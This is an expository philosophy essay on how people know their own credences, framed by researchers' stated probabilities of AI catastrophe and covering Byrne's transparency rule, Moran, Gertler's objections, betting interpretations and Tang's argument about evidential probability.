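# Introspective Self-Knowledge of One's Own Credences

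## What a credence is and what knowing your own would involve

A credence is a degree of belief. A person can be nearly certain that the corner shop is open, fairly confident that it has milk and very doubtful that it has saffron. Philosophers usually model each of these attitudes as a number from 0 to 1, where 1 is certainty that the claim is true and 0 is certainty that it is false. People casually report such numbers about themselves ("I'm 90% sure I locked the door"), which raises the question of how they know their own credences, and how well.

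The question now bears on public debate. People who work on artificial intelligence often state a "p(doom)", their probability that AI will cause human extinction or a comparably severe and lasting disaster. According to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), stated odds of 10%, 20% and sometimes far more became a concern for lawmakers, investors and millions of other people in September 2026, when Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned and explained why in a widely read post.

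Suppose a journalist asks another such researcher for her probability, and she answers "about 10%". What has she reported?

### Four things the number might be

On the natural reading, she has reported a credence she already had before the journalist asked, much as a patient has a blood pressure before the nurse measures it. Her answer would then be a claim about her own mind, and it would be mistaken if her credence was really 3% or 30%, whatever AI goes on to do.

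But she may have meant that the arguments and data she has seen support the prediction of catastrophe to a degree of about 10%. This is an evidential probability, which measures how strongly a body of evidence supports a proposition. It is not a fact about her, and a colleague who has read the same material could correct her on it. It can also differ from her credence. A gambler who has just watched a roulette wheel come up black six times may agree that the evidence favours red no more than it did before, and still be more confident than before that the next spin will be red.

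Another possibility is that she had no settled degree of confidence until the journalist asked, and arrived at 10% by thinking about the question. Her estimate can still be honest, and it may become her credence from then on, in which case she knows her credence as of that moment. But she did not discover a credence she already had. Gertler's *Self-knowledge and the transparency of belief* (2011) raises this worry about the popular idea that people learn whether they believe something by considering whether it is true. Considering the question may create a new belief instead of revealing an old one. Many philosophers would not count the result as introspection. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Introspection* (2010) calls their requirement the "detection condition", which says that the state must exist before the person detects it. The entry's example of a failure is someone who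 says silently to herself that she is saying a certain nonsense phrase, without knowing beforehand what the phrase will be. She knows that her remark is true, but she made it true by saying it.

Finally, she may have borrowed the figure. Perhaps her colleagues say 10%, or she once read that it was typical. The figure may still be her credence, since someone who hears a forecast of a 30% chance of rain usually adopts that number as their own. But people also repeat a number because the conversation calls for one, and then it is better evidence of what the people around them say than of how sure they are.

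An answer can fit more than one of these descriptions, since a researcher might weigh the evidence on the spot and adopt the result. But different findings would count against each description. Suppose she gives 2% to another interviewer a week later, having learned nothing in between. That would count against the idea that she accurately reads off a standing credence, but it would be unsurprising if she makes up an estimate each time.

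### Outright belief and credence

Outright belief is believing that something is so, with no degree attached. In the textbook chapter *Beliefs and Degrees of Belief*, Michael Titelbaum uses the example of a physicist friend to show why this is too coarse for many purposes. She believes that nuclear fusion power is viable and that her car's brakes work. She stakes her life on the brakes several times a day and would never stake it on fusion, but a record of only her outright beliefs would not show this difference. When she reads about new difficulties in reactor design, she becomes less sure that fusion is viable but still believes it, so the record stays the same.

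Comparisons solve part of this problem. They tell us that she is surer of the brakes than of fusion, but not how much surer. Titelbaum imagines an academic who has one job offer and is hoping for a better one. A friend at the preferred university tells him that two candidates are left and that he is the more likely to get the post. Before he turns down the offer he has, he will want to know how much more likely, because a split of 51 to 49 might not be enough. Titelbaum takes the classification from Rudolf Carnap, who illustrated it with heat. A room can be warm, warmer than another, or at a certain temperature, and people talk about belief in the same three ways.

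Philosophers disagree about whether credence is an everyday notion. In his half of Clarke and Staffel's *Are Credences Different from Beliefs?* (2022), Roger Clarke argues that it is a technical one, which Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti introduced in the 1920s and 1930s as a generalisation of belief, roughly as the ellipse generalises the circle. Ramsey described the degree of a belief, vaguely, as he admitted, as "the extent to which we are prepared to act on it". Dogramaci's *Knowing Our Degrees of Belief* (2016) treats credence as an ordinary notion that people grasp at least dimly without any theory. The dispute matters for self-knowledge because, if theorists defined credence to explain choices, there is no special reason to expect people to know their credences by introspection, just as they don't know their reaction times that way. But it would be odd for people to have no idea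 how sure they are if credence is what they have always meant by being more or less sure. Clarke and Dogramaci can both accept that speech is some guide to credence. Clarke notes that people hedge more as their credence falls, from "the cat is definitely on the mat" down through "probably" to "I'm not sure, but maybe".

A person can know what they outright believe and still know very little about their credences. The researcher who answers 10% does not believe that AI will cause a catastrophe, and neither does someone at 1% or, presumably, someone at 40%. A theory could therefore fully explain how all three know that they lack the belief without explaining how they know their credences. This gap matters because philosophers have built their theories of introspection mostly around outright belief. Dogramaci could hardly find any discussion of degrees of belief in that large literature.

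Most theorists who work with credences now treat the number as a feature of the attitude, not as part of what the person is thinking about. On that view, someone can have a credence of 10% in catastrophe without ever having had a thought with "10%" in it. The alternative is to treat a credence of 10% as an outright belief that the probability is 10%. Titelbaum reports that philosophers now think this unlikely to work. David Christensen, among others, has asked what such a belief would be about. If it is about frequencies, a voter would need views on how often parties like hers win before she could be gloomy about the next election, and she plainly doesn't need them.

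### Peculiar and privileged access

Introspection is whatever way a person has of learning about her own mind that others cannot use to learn about it. She has peculiar access to her mental states if she can know them in a way that she cannot know anyone else's, and privileged access if she is more likely than other people to be right about them. Byrne's *Introspection and Evidence* illustrates both with an itch. To find out that a friend has an itch, a person has to see him scratch, notice the insect bite or hear him complain. The friend needs none of this evidence, and he is also less likely to be wrong.

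Privileged and peculiar access usually go together, but Alex Byrne, in his contribution to Byrne and Boyle's *Self-Knowledge and Transparency* (2011), points out that neither entails the other. Someone might learn about her tastes only by watching what she does, concluding, for example, that she likes Thai food because she keeps driving across town to get it. Her access is not peculiar, because anybody could use that method on her. It is still privileged, because she sees much more of her own behavior than her friends do and so will probably be right about her tastes more often than they are.

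Byrne's clairvoyant illustrates the reverse case. Predictions about who will win horse races pop into this man's head without any evidence, and most turn out to be wrong. A person's sense of her own confidence could likewise be available only to her and still be unreliable, so that a husband who watches how she saves, plans and argues is a better judge of what she expects. The idea of introspection doesn't rule this out. Even if a person has a special way of finding out her credences, the claim that it is reliable needs separate evidence.

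Privileged access is also only comparative. In another of Byrne's examples, a novice astronomer may be bad at telling whether he is seeing a planet, because he confuses the pole star with Venus. He will be even worse at telling whether the astronomer next to him is seeing one, since her eyes may be shut. A researcher could likewise know her own credence in AI catastrophe better than anyone else does and still be wrong about it by a factor of five. Some philosophers set a higher bar. In the Blog of the APA's *Seeing Through Ourselves* (2025), access counts as privileged when beliefs about one's own mind are more likely to be knowledge than beliefs about other minds or everyday objects. A person who knows her credences better than her colleagues do might still fail that test, because she may be much better at judging everyday matters such as where her keys are.

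Philosophers also disagree about how broadly to define introspection. Byrne lets the word cover any unaided means by which people know their present mental states, even if those means turn out to be the same ordinary observation they use on their neighbours. The conditions in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy are closer to the narrower sense given above. The process must yield knowledge only of one's own mind, and the state must be current or very recent. So a researcher who answers "10%" today because she remembers writing it on a questionnaire last spring is relying on memory rather than introspection.

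### How much of a credence a person might know

Knowledge of one's own credence comes in degrees. A person might know only which of two claims she is surer of, or she might know the number, and there are useful levels of precision in between.

| What she knows | What she could say |
|---|---|
| Order | "I'm surer that AI will cause a catastrophe than that an asteroid will." |
| Rough level | "I think a catastrophe is unlikely, but I wouldn't rule it out." |
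| Ratios | "I'm twice as sure of a catastrophe from AI as of one from a pandemic." |
| A number | "My credence is 0.1." |

Someone can know how her credences rank without knowing even roughly how large they are. Suppose the researcher divides the future into AI catastrophe, serious harm from AI that humanity recovers from, and neither, and knows only that she finds catastrophe the least likely and "neither" the most likely. Her credences might be 0.10, 0.30 and 0.60, or they might be 0.01, 0.02 and 0.97. Both sets have the right order and add up to 1, but the credence in catastrophe is ten times higher in the first.

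Ratios tell her far more, and she can calculate her credence from them if her credences in a claim and its negation add up to 1, as the probability axioms require. Suppose she is nine times as sure that there will be no catastrophe as that there will be one. Then ten times her credence in catastrophe equals 1, so that credence is 0.1. But actual people's credences may not add up to 1, and then the ratio alone doesn't determine the number.

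Dogramaci holds that nobody can honestly report exact credences, at least on most ordinary matters outside a casino, but that he still knows roughly how strongly he believes things. He can say that his degree of belief is fairly low for one claim, very high for another, and about fifty-fifty for a third. This sounds right as a description of everyday life. Someone who says "about 10%" may be acknowledging the same limit.

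A person's confidence may also have no precise degree for her to know. Titelbaum observes that the Beatles were better than the Monkees, but not by any numerical amount. Likewise, a person may be more confident that a party will lose than that it will win without there being a fact about how much more. There can even be no fact about which of two claims she is more confident in. Titelbaum doubts that he could say whether he is more confident of human-caused global warming or of a Democratic defeat at the next election. Numbers can still describe an attitude that has enough structure. To the complaint that people "don't have numbers in their heads", he replies that molecules don't fly around with numbers pinned to them, and physicists still measure temperature. A person who cannot get from "unlikely" to "10%" might therefore be failing to notice a precise credence, or might correctly recognize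 that she doesn't have one.

### Why a bet will not settle it

Many theorists would rather infer people's credences from the bets they will accept than ask them. *Betting Interpretation and the Problem of Interference* (Rabinowicz and Eriksson 2014) sets out the betting interpretation, on which a person's credence is the price of a bet divided by its prize, at the price where she would willingly take either side. If she would buy or sell for 10 cents a bet that pays a dollar, her credence is 0.1. The method is appealing because choices can be observed. An ordinary bet on extinction does not work, because whoever wins it will not be alive to collect. The known solution is for the believer in the danger to receive money now and repay the sceptic with a premium if everyone is still alive later. The economist Bryan Caplan, who dismisses the danger, has made two such bets, and notes in *Another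 End-of-the-World Bet* that the newer one will double his money in under four years, while the one from 2017 needed twelve. But as a commenter pointed out under *I bet Greg Colbourn 10 k€ that AI will not kill us*, a payment now in exchange for a larger one later is a loan, so the terms depend on interest rates. Suppose someone's credence in extinction within four years is 0.1, and she otherwise values money the same now and later. For each euro she receives today, she should be willing to promise at most 1 ÷ 0.9, or about €1.11, in four years, which is interest of 2.7% a year. Plenty of people with no fear of extinction would borrow at that rate, so her accepting the deal reveals next to nothing about her credence. When behaviour is so uninformative, it is attractive to suppose that she can learn her credence by introspection.

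Ramsey thought a degree of belief could not be the strength of a feeling that people introspect, because the beliefs they hold most strongly often come with practically no feeling at all. Dogramaci accepts this but still leaves room for introspecting credences, since a person might be able to tell how sure she is without detecting a feeling.

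## Learning what you believe by considering the world

On the most discussed account of how people know their outright beliefs, they consider the world and don't need any inner feeling. The account starts from an observation in Gareth Evans's *The Varieties of Reference* (1982). Evans wrote that if someone asks him whether he thinks there is going to be a third world war, he must attend to "precisely the same outward phenomena" as he would to answer whether there will be one. He thinks about armies, alliances and governments, and once he has decided whether there will be a war, he has also settled what he believes. Philosophers call this the transparency method because the person looks through her belief to what it is about.

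Evans overstated his point when he wrote "must". As Gertler notes, someone might remember telling a friend that morning that war was close, and conclude from the memory that she believes it. She might also answer, without thinking about geopolitics, that she has never considered the matter and has no view. The second example comes from *Eyes Directed Outward* (Conlan, Merlo and Wright, 2020), a long review of a book by Alex Byrne, who has done the most to develop Evans's idea. The claim worth defending is that people *can* find out what they believe by considering the world, and usually do.

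People often think about the world when asked what they believe, but this doesn't yet show how they know their beliefs. In *Inferential Justification and the Transparency of Belief*, Barnett warns that everyday questions about our minds are often polite ways of asking about the world. He uses the example of a stranger who asks, "Do you know how to get to Washington Square Park?" A helpful person thinks about the route, but only because the stranger wants directions. If the stranger were merely curious about her knowledge of the city, she could say yes without picturing the route. Similarly, a friend who asks whether you think there will be a war probably wants to discuss the war.

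### Byrne's rule

Evans did not explain how a person gets from a conclusion about war to knowledge of her own belief. According to Byrne, she infers that she has the belief from the conclusion itself. He states the inference as a rule, where p is any claim: if p, believe that you believe that p. Gertler breaks it into two steps. The person first tries to determine whether p is true and then, if it is, believes that she believes it. For example, a woman looks out of the window, concludes that it is raining, and then concludes that she believes it is raining.

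Someone who reasons "It is raining, so I believe that it is raining" reaches a true conclusion, although the reasoning looks bad because it often rains without her knowing. Inferring anything from a premise requires believing the premise, so by the time she concludes that she believes it is raining, she does believe it. Byrne calls the rule she follows self-verifying for this reason. The reasoner could in principle lose the belief partway through the inference, but Byrne sets this possibility aside because the reasoning is only one step long.

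Trying to follow the rule "if p, believe that you believe that p" gives a person a true belief about herself even when p is false. On Byrne's definition, she strictly follows the rule only when she recognises that p, which requires p to be true. If she mistakes the spray from a garden sprinkler for rain, she is only trying to follow the rule, but she still correctly believes that she believes it is raining. This makes the rule *strongly* self-verifying. The rule "if p, believe that you know that p" lacks this property, because it gives her a true belief when she has seen real rain but a false one when she has seen the sprinkler.

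A person can also know that she believes p when her reasons for believing p are bad. Byrne borrows an example from André Gallois, who had earlier discussed the same inference. A man believes that he will meet a beautiful stranger because his fortune-teller said so. The belief is false and he has no good reason for it, but he knows that he holds it. This seems to be a problem for Byrne, because inferences from falsehoods don't usually produce knowledge. In his half of Byrne and Boyle, he replies that such inferences normally fail to produce knowledge because their conclusions are true only by luck, if they are true at all. Someone who trusts a broken barometer may be right about the air pressure today, but she could easily have been wrong. The fortune-teller's client isn't lucky in this way, because if he had rejected the prediction, he would not have had the premise from which to infer that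 he believed it.

Byrne admits that this doesn't prove that the method gives knowledge, since a belief might be safe from error and still fail to be knowledge for some other reason. But he is describing what he thinks people already do, and they evidently know that they have many of their beliefs. In his view, it is up to critics to show that the method can't be the source of this knowledge.

The rule would explain why people's access to their own beliefs is both privileged and peculiar. It is privileged because the inference always produces a true belief, and peculiar because the inference is unreliable when applied to anyone else. A person who reasoned from "it is raining" to "André believes that it is raining" would often be wrong. Another advantage of the account is that it requires only the concept of belief and the abilities that people use to learn about everything else. Byrne supports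 the account by arguing that nobody seems to reason as well as ever but have to learn what they think by watching what they do. Some people should be in that condition if a separate faculty detected their mental states, because they could lose that faculty alone.

### Moran's alternative: deciding what to believe

In *Authority and Estrangement* (2001), Richard Moran built an influential account on the same observation but drew a different lesson from it. He holds that when a person answers "do I believe this?" by asking whether it is true, she is making up her mind. A juror who has heard the evidence and says "I believe he's guilty" has reached a verdict and committed herself to it, rather than looked inside herself and found an opinion there. For Moran, this commitment distinguishes her relation to her own beliefs from her relation to anybody else's, because it makes her answerable for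 them in a way that she isn't for a neighbour's beliefs, even if she can predict or explain those.

Byrne thinks that Moran has generalised from too few examples. Byrne's own examples, from 2011, are two beliefs about Barack Obama. If someone asks Byrne whether he believes that Obama will be re-elected, he might weigh the president's successes and failures and reach a conclusion for the first time. He has nothing to weigh when the question is whether he believes that Obama was born in Hawaii. He recalls that Obama was born there and concludes that he believes it. The rule covers both cases because it does not specify how a person establishes that p.

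Matthew Boyle defends Moran by arguing that deliberative self-knowledge is fundamental. Anyone who can make assertions, he reasons, can say that p when she takes there to be sufficient grounds for p. Since taking something to be true is believing it, she is already entitled to put "I believe" in front of whatever she sincerely asserts. Byrne replies that this applies equally to people who made up their minds years ago, and so gives deliberation no special place. He seems right, because people deliberate about very few of their many beliefs on any given day, and a theory of how they know their beliefs has to cover the rest.

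Moran's account fits many answers better than Byrne's examples suggest. When someone is asked a hard question they have never settled, "yes, I believe so" may be more a commitment to defend the claim than a report of a belief.

### How can the weather be evidence about a mind?

Both accounts face the puzzle of transparency, which Moran himself stated in a 2003 paper. Reasons to expect rain are about the weather, not about a person's beliefs, so what right does she have to answer a question about what she believes by considering those reasons? His solution is that she has the right if she can assume that the conclusion of her reflection determines what she believes.

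In *The Puzzle of Transparency*, Neta finds Moran's account incomplete. A person who concludes that p trivially believes that p, because believing it is part of what concluding it means. But Moran does not explain what entitles her to the substantial assumption that her reflection settles what she believes. Neta adds that this entitlement may be stronger for some people and topics than for others. This seems important, because reflection probably settles what a commuter believes about train times but may do much less to settle what she believes about her children's honesty.

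Gallois offered a different defence, arguing that people who did not reason in this way would end up with an irrational picture of the world. He imagines a creationist who converts to the theory of evolution but never ascribed the old belief to himself. Gallois argues that because the convert can't remember that yesterday he *believed* life to be six thousand years old, he will remember instead that yesterday life *was* six thousand years old, which contradicts what he now thinks. Byrne, though an ally, rejects the argument because an animal with no concept of belief can change its mind without contradicting itself. Its new belief replaces the old one, and the convert would likewise not remember yesterday's view at all.

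Byrne answers the puzzle by appealing to reliability, and Barnett explains this answer by distinguishing two views of when an inference gives knowledge. The first requires the premise to be a reliable sign of the conclusion, as a working barometer's reading is of the pressure. Byrne's inference fails that test, since rain is not a sign of what anyone believes. The second requires only that the process of inferring be reliable. Byrne's inference passes because anyone who makes it thereby makes its conclusion true.

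Barnett accepts that Byrne has an answer here but denies that this kind of reliability can justify the conclusion. He holds that a good reason must show that the conclusion is true, and one of his tests for this is to treat the premise as a mere supposition. If a person supposes that the barometer reads "low", it follows under that supposition that the pressure is low, and she can sensibly assert "if it reads 'low', the pressure is low". But if she supposes that the number of stars is even, it doesn't follow that she believes it is even. If p were a good reason to think that one believes p, she could assert "if the number of stars is even, I believe that it is even", and the same for every other claim, which would amount to claiming that she is omniscient.

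Another of his tests concerns evidence that falls short of settling the matter. Rain is a good reason to expect the organisers to cancel a tennis match, so someone who becomes fairly sure of rain should become fairly sure of the cancellation. But if she is only fairly sure that it will rain, she should not become fairly sure that she *believes* it will rain. Presumably she can tell that she doesn't, because she has not made up her mind. (This test assumes that being fairly sure is not enough for outright belief.)

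Byrne replies to the first test by comparing his rule to one in modal logic, the study of necessity and possibility. A logician who has proved p without relying on any assumptions may write "necessarily p" on the next line, but not if she has merely supposed p. Byrne thinks his rule likewise applies only to what a person actually accepts. Barnett doubts that the logician's rule is a good model of reasoning. Knowing that she has proved p may give the logician a reason to think p necessary, but p alone does not.

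Conlan and colleagues argue that Byrne cannot answer the objection by denying that the step from "p" to "I believe that p" is an inference. Something still has to produce the step, and that looks like the special mechanism Byrne hoped to do without. He also cannot easily say that people take the step by following a rule without treating p as a reason. People cannot form beliefs at will, so a rule for forming them can guide someone only if accepting its condition normally produces the belief by itself. It is hard to see why accepting p would do so if p gives her no reason to hold the belief.

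They also object that nobody follows the rule at all, which they consider fatal if correct. The rule requires people to believe that they believe whichever is true, that Proxima Centauri has more than two planets or that it doesn't, yet nobody feels at fault for having no opinion. If Byrne restricts the rule to claims that a person has concluded are true, she will have to know what she has concluded, which is the kind of self-knowledge he set out to explain. This objection looks weaker than the others. One of Byrne's simpler rules is that if the doorbell rings, you should believe that someone is at the door. People follow this rule without feeling at fault over visitors who rang while they were out. They follow it when they hear the bell, without first having to establish that they have heard it.

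Other philosophers accept that people learn their beliefs by considering the world but reject Byrne's inference. Barz, in *The puzzle of transparency and how to solve it*, tries to justify the step with a premise about the silent mental utterance that a person produces when she judges that p. *Embedded Mental Action in Self-Attribution of Belief* replaces the step with a single mental act that is both the judgement that it is raining and the self-attribution of that belief. Byrne (2026) defends his version in *Replies to Moran, Gallois, and Bar-On and Johnson*, which answers those four philosophers' main objections to his book *Transparency and Self-Knowledge* (2018) but leaves aside the rival account that Dorit Bar-On and Drew Johnson sketched.

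The puzzle is about whether the conclusion is justified. Its accuracy is much less controversial, and Barnett grants that the inference reliably yields true self-ascriptions. For anyone deciding how far to trust people's statements of belief, the more worrying cases are those in which people using the method miss a belief they have or report one they did not have when they were asked.

### Beliefs that the method misses

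Moran describes a case of the first kind in *Authority and Estrangement*. A woman in psychoanalysis becomes convinced, by her analyst's interpretations and her own view of the evidence, that she has a sense that someone close to her has betrayed her. But when she considers whether that person did betray her, she concludes that they did not, or she cannot decide. The transparency method would lead her to deny an attitude that is shaping her life. She knows about this attitude only as her analyst does, by interpreting evidence about herself.

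Moran does not think this refutes him. In his terms, the patient can *attribute* the belief to herself but cannot *avow* it, that is, state it as her own view of what happened. He claims that a person who cannot report her beliefs by considering their subject matter is estranged from herself and less than fully rational, and the patient is a good example. Boyle uses the same idea against Byrne. According to *Understanding Baseless Self-Knowledge*, he complains that inferential theories make a form of alienation part of all first-person self-knowledge. On this view, if Byrne is right, everyone learns of their beliefs as the patient does, by drawing conclusions about themselves.

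But a case can fit Moran's theory of rationality and still count against the method's reliability. Gertler gives a more everyday example. Nick grew up believing that spilling salt brings bad luck unless you immediately throw a pinch over your shoulder. As an adult he regards this as pure superstition and can cite the evidence against it. Yet whenever he spills salt, he feels a sense of doom and reaches for a pinch. In self-destructive moods, he spills salt on purpose and omits the ritual. If someone asks him whether he believes that spilling salt brings bad luck, he will consider the evidence and say no. He would do better to imagine the grains falling, notice his dread and conclude that he still believes it. He would then be attending to his own reactions rather than to whether spilling salt is dangerous.

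A defender of transparency can deny that Nick's attitude is a belief. Tamar Gendler calls such attitudes, which persist despite a person's considered judgement, "aliefs". Gertler thinks that this is mostly a dispute about words, though she worries that distinguishing alief from belief makes belief sound more rational than it is. Byrne suggested to her that Nick does believe that salt is harmless, so the method finds what it should. She agrees but replies that Nick also believes the opposite, since that belief explains much of what he does, and that the method reveals only one of these contradictory beliefs.

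It is hard to say whether such cases are rare. Psychologists use the term "belief perseverance" for the tendency to keep believing something after learning that the grounds for it were bad, and Gertler concedes that nobody can say precisely how common it is. She mentions people who remain convinced of a spouse's fidelity despite abundant evidence to the contrary. She also appeals to the Implicit Association Test, which researchers use to look for biases that people do not report, and describes the biases as "clearly a species of belief". That is a bold reading, because the test measures how quickly people pair words or images, and a person may be quick to pair women with the home without believing anything in particular about women.

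Some of these attitudes may not be hidden. Germein, in *Two objections to Moran's transparency account*, discusses Jonathan Way's argument that people can have ordinary self-knowledge of irrational attitudes that are not transparent. If Way is right, Nick may know about his superstition as readily as his other beliefs, but the transparency method does not explain how.

### Beliefs that the question creates

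Gertler's other main objection, which does not depend on repression or superstition, is that Byrne's rule wrongly lets a person who wonders whether she believes something conclude that she does, even if she did not believe it when she began to wonder. For example, a woman has been reading indoors and has no opinion about the weather when someone asks whether she believes that it is raining. She looks out of the window, sees rain and says yes. Her answer is true when she gives it, but it would have been false when she heard the question.

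Gertler compares Byrne's rule with one for finding out whether your toes are wiggling: try to wiggle them, and if you succeed, believe that they are wiggling. The toe rule never gives a false result, but you can't use it to learn what your toes were doing before you tried. She concludes that people who use Byrne's rule treat a question about what they believe as a prompt to form a judgement rather than to find out what they already think.

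Byrne's book does give a rule for recognising that you lack a belief: if you are in a poor position to judge whether p, believe that you do not believe that p. Someone who is far from New Delhi and has seen no news from there can conclude that she has no belief about whether it is raining there. The woman with the book could use this rule before going to the window. But the rule is not self-verifying, because people often have beliefs about things they are in a poor position to judge. If the fortune-teller's client admitted to himself that he had no real evidence about the beautiful stranger, he would conclude by this rule that he did not expect to meet her, though he might still expect to. Conlan and colleagues object that people seem to know what they don't believe as securely as they know what they do. Byrne accepts, and even welcomes, the implication that knowledge of what we don't believe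 is less secure.

A more natural remedy is to forbid new evidence. Most of a person's beliefs are stored dispositions that she isn't thinking about at any given moment, and Gertler considers how she might reveal one without changing it. Few people have ever considered whether there are bicycles on the moon, but when asked, they immediately say they believe there are none, because they already know that nobody lives there and that astronauts would have had no use for one. As long as they rely only on information they already have, their answer will usually reflect how they were disposed to judge before anyone asked. Gertler argues that this is no longer the transparency method, because a person who must use only the information she already has is looking inward even while she thinks about the moon. She compares this to a diner testing whether he can recognise, in a mirror, the woman at the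 table behind him. His attention is on her, but he has to keep facing the mirror, because turning round would spoil the test.

Restricting yourself to evidence you already have doesn't always protect your old belief. In Gertler's example, Lucy has long believed that she will marry her partner, Schroeder, and on the whole her evidence supports this. When someone asks what she thinks will happen between them, she is worried about money and remembers that Schroeder plays the piano all day and earns very little. She answers that she doubts they will ever marry. She has used only evidence she already had, but an unrepresentative part of it. Gertler based the example on work by Timothy Wilson and Dolores Kraft, who argued in 1993 that people asked to explain their feelings about a partner give reasons that are plausible, accessible and easy to put into words, and often shift their feelings to match.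 Lucy's doubt could likewise replace her old belief, which her answer misreported. Wilson and Kraft studied feelings, and Gertler's extension of their work to beliefs is a fairly small step.

Byrne replies that he never proposed reopening the question. In a note to his 2011 paper, he denies that a person can learn what she believed earlier by examining the evidence later. He also accepts the point, which he credits to Nishi Shah and David Velleman, that a person who wants to know what she believes now should not start a new investigation. When her mind is made up, she should just recall the fact, as Byrne recalls that Obama was born in Hawaii. On this advice, Lucy should have reported the first answer that came to her instead of going over Schroeder's finances.

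Conlan and colleagues doubt that this is still a way of learning about one's mind from the world. They imagine a man with a neurotic conviction that there will be a third world war. He never investigated the matter, so he has no finding to remember. If he asks himself whether war is coming and answers yes, he is really consulting his own fixed opinion, and they call the appeal to Byrne's rule here "arguably a sham". Byrne could reply that it seems to the man that he is only thinking about war.

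Recall is probably the most accurate way for a person to find out what she believes. It works well for anything she once learned and can remember, such as the capital of Denmark. It helps less with questions she may never have settled, because she may be unable to tell whether she is remembering an answer or working one out. Gertler notes that people reach a view on whether there are bicycles on the moon so quickly that they are probably unaware of having reasoned.

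## Whether considering the world also reveals a degree of belief

A woman who wonders whether she believes that war is coming can ask herself whether it is. That question won't help much if she wants to know how confident she is. If her credence in war is 0.3, she won't conclude that there will be a war, so she lacks the premise she needs to apply Byrne's rule. At best she can work out that she lacks the belief. The obvious repair is to ask instead how likely a war is, answer "about 30%", and conclude that she is about 30% confident of one.

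In *Transparency and Partial Beliefs*, Tang argues that this repair fails whatever kind of probability she has in mind. He thinks the failure should also worry people who accept the transparency method for outright belief. It would be surprising if people learned what they believe by looking outward but learned how strongly they believe it in an entirely different way. If they knew their credences through an inner sense, a faculty that perceives mental states, it would be hard to see why that faculty would not also detect their outright beliefs. Byrne reasoned similarly about desires and intentions in 2005. Tang finds the worry more serious for credences, because a credence is much more like a belief than a desire is.

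Tang requires only that the method typically work and that its answers be roughly right, so someone who judges rain "quite likely" may conclude that she is quite confident of it. He excludes people whose ability to know their own minds is impaired, like Moran's patient, but not people who are merely less than perfectly rational, since the method is supposed to explain how ordinary people know their minds. A good counterexample must therefore involve someone who knows her own credence in the normal way but would get a different answer, or none, by asking how likely the thing is.

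### What "likely" has to mean

"It is 80% likely to rain" might just mean "I am 80% confident that it will rain". If so, someone who asks herself how likely rain is would only be asking how confident she is, and the transparency method would explain nothing. Credal expressivism, the view that "probably p" expresses the speaker's credence in p and does not describe it, does not help either. If it is right, someone who says that rain is 80% likely is voicing her confidence without making any judgement about the weather. Dogramaci still recommends expressivism to defenders of transparency, but by Tang's standard someone using the method would then no longer be looking outward.

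So the question must be about a probability other than the person's own confidence. Tang calls any such probability "objective", including evidential probability, which depends on a body of evidence but not on how anyone responds to it.

### Frequencies and chances

A relative frequency is the share of cases in which something happens. If a coin lands heads in eight of ten tosses, its relative frequency of heads is 0.8, and people often base their confidence on figures like this. But Ida, a recurring character in Tang's examples, is 80% confident that the universe originated with the Big Bang, and the universe came into existence only once. If someone asks her how frequently the universe originated with a Big Bang, she may think the question makes no sense, or she may say that the frequency is 1 if the theory is true and 0 if it is false. She cannot get to 80% from either response, yet she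 knows that she is about 80% confident.

The same problem can arise with repeatable events. Ida knows that her coin is either two-headed or two-tailed, but not which. She is 50% confident that it will land heads, which seems sensible. But she knows that a two-headed coin always lands heads and a two-tailed one never does, so when she considers the frequency of heads, she can only say that it is 1 or 0.

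Objective chance, a probability that belongs to the world, at least makes sense for events that happen once. Ida could think that the universe had a 0.8 chance of beginning as it did. But the coin is a counterexample to this proposal too, because its chance of landing heads is also either 1 or 0.

Tang's other example against chance is about testimony. Jack has no idea whether some claim is true or what its chance of being true is. Sue tells him it is true, and he knows that she is right in 60% of what she says. He becomes 60% confident, which seems reasonable. But he would be wrong to say that the claim has a chance of 0.6. Perhaps 60% of the things Sue says have a chance of 1 and the other 40% have a chance of 0, in which case nothing she says has a chance of 0.6. Her reliability is a fact about her statements as a group, and Jack learns nothing from it about the chance of this one.

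Tang raises another objection to chance but decides not to press it. Suppose someone tossed a fair coin yesterday and Ida is 50% confident that it landed heads. Philosophers such as David Lewis hold that a past event has a chance of 1 if it happened and 0 if it did not. If Ida agrees, she cannot learn how confident she is by considering the chance of heads. But most people have no theory of chance, and Tang grants that they may willingly say that yesterday's toss had a fifty-fifty chance of being heads. The example of the coin with two identical faces does not depend on any such theory.

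Ida can't get her credence from the coin's possible chances alone. She could average them, 1 and 0, with a weight of one half each to arrive at 0.5, but those weights can't be chances. The coin is already of one kind or the other, so its chance of being two-headed is itself 1 or 0. If the weights are her own degrees of confidence, she has to know one credence before she can find another. The remaining basis for the weights is that her evidence supports the two possibilities equally, which is a claim about evidential probability.

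### How strongly the evidence supports it

Evidential probability accounts for all the cases so far. Ida can judge that her evidence supports the Big Bang theory to degree 0.8 and heads to degree 0.5, and Jack can judge that Sue's word supports her claim to degree 0.6. Tang adds that these judgements may explain why Ida and Jack have their credences.

It is also the kind of probability that people usually seem to mean. In *Belief about Probability*, Buchanan and Dogramaci (2024) describe a case in which the toss of a fair coin decides whether the second toss will use a double-headed or a double-tailed coin. They call it "a firm piece of common sense" that the second toss has a ½ probability of landing heads, though the objective probability of heads is 0 or 1. They are surely right that most people would answer "fifty-fifty".

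Tang thinks there is an answer to the objection that Ida can't consult her evidence without first finding out what she believes. If asked what evidence there is for rain, a person can reply that the sky is dark. She is relying on her belief that it is dark, as anyone who reasons relies on their beliefs, but she is talking about the sky. Gertler made a similar objection about people who restrict themselves to information they already have. Tang's own objections are different, and the simplest is about memory.

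Tang imagines that he was once 50% confident of some claim. Someone he knew to be fairly reliable then told him it was true, which raised his confidence to 80%. His memory has since faded a little, and he is now 70% confident. He has forgotten the original evidence and gained no more. If he now asks how strongly his evidence supports the claim, he will not arrive at 70%, because he no longer has the evidence that put him above 50%. A defender might say that he has other evidence, namely how clearly he seems to remember that the claim is true. Tang agrees that this could indicate how confident he is, but to inspect the clarity of his memory is to examine his own mind.

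Ida is also somewhat confident of a complex mathematical statement. On the usual definition of evidential probability, mathematical truths have a probability of 1 on any evidence, and mathematical falsehoods have a probability of 0. Ida knows this, so when she asks how strongly her evidence supports the statement, she can say only that the answer is 1 or 0. This leaves her with the same problem she had with the coin.

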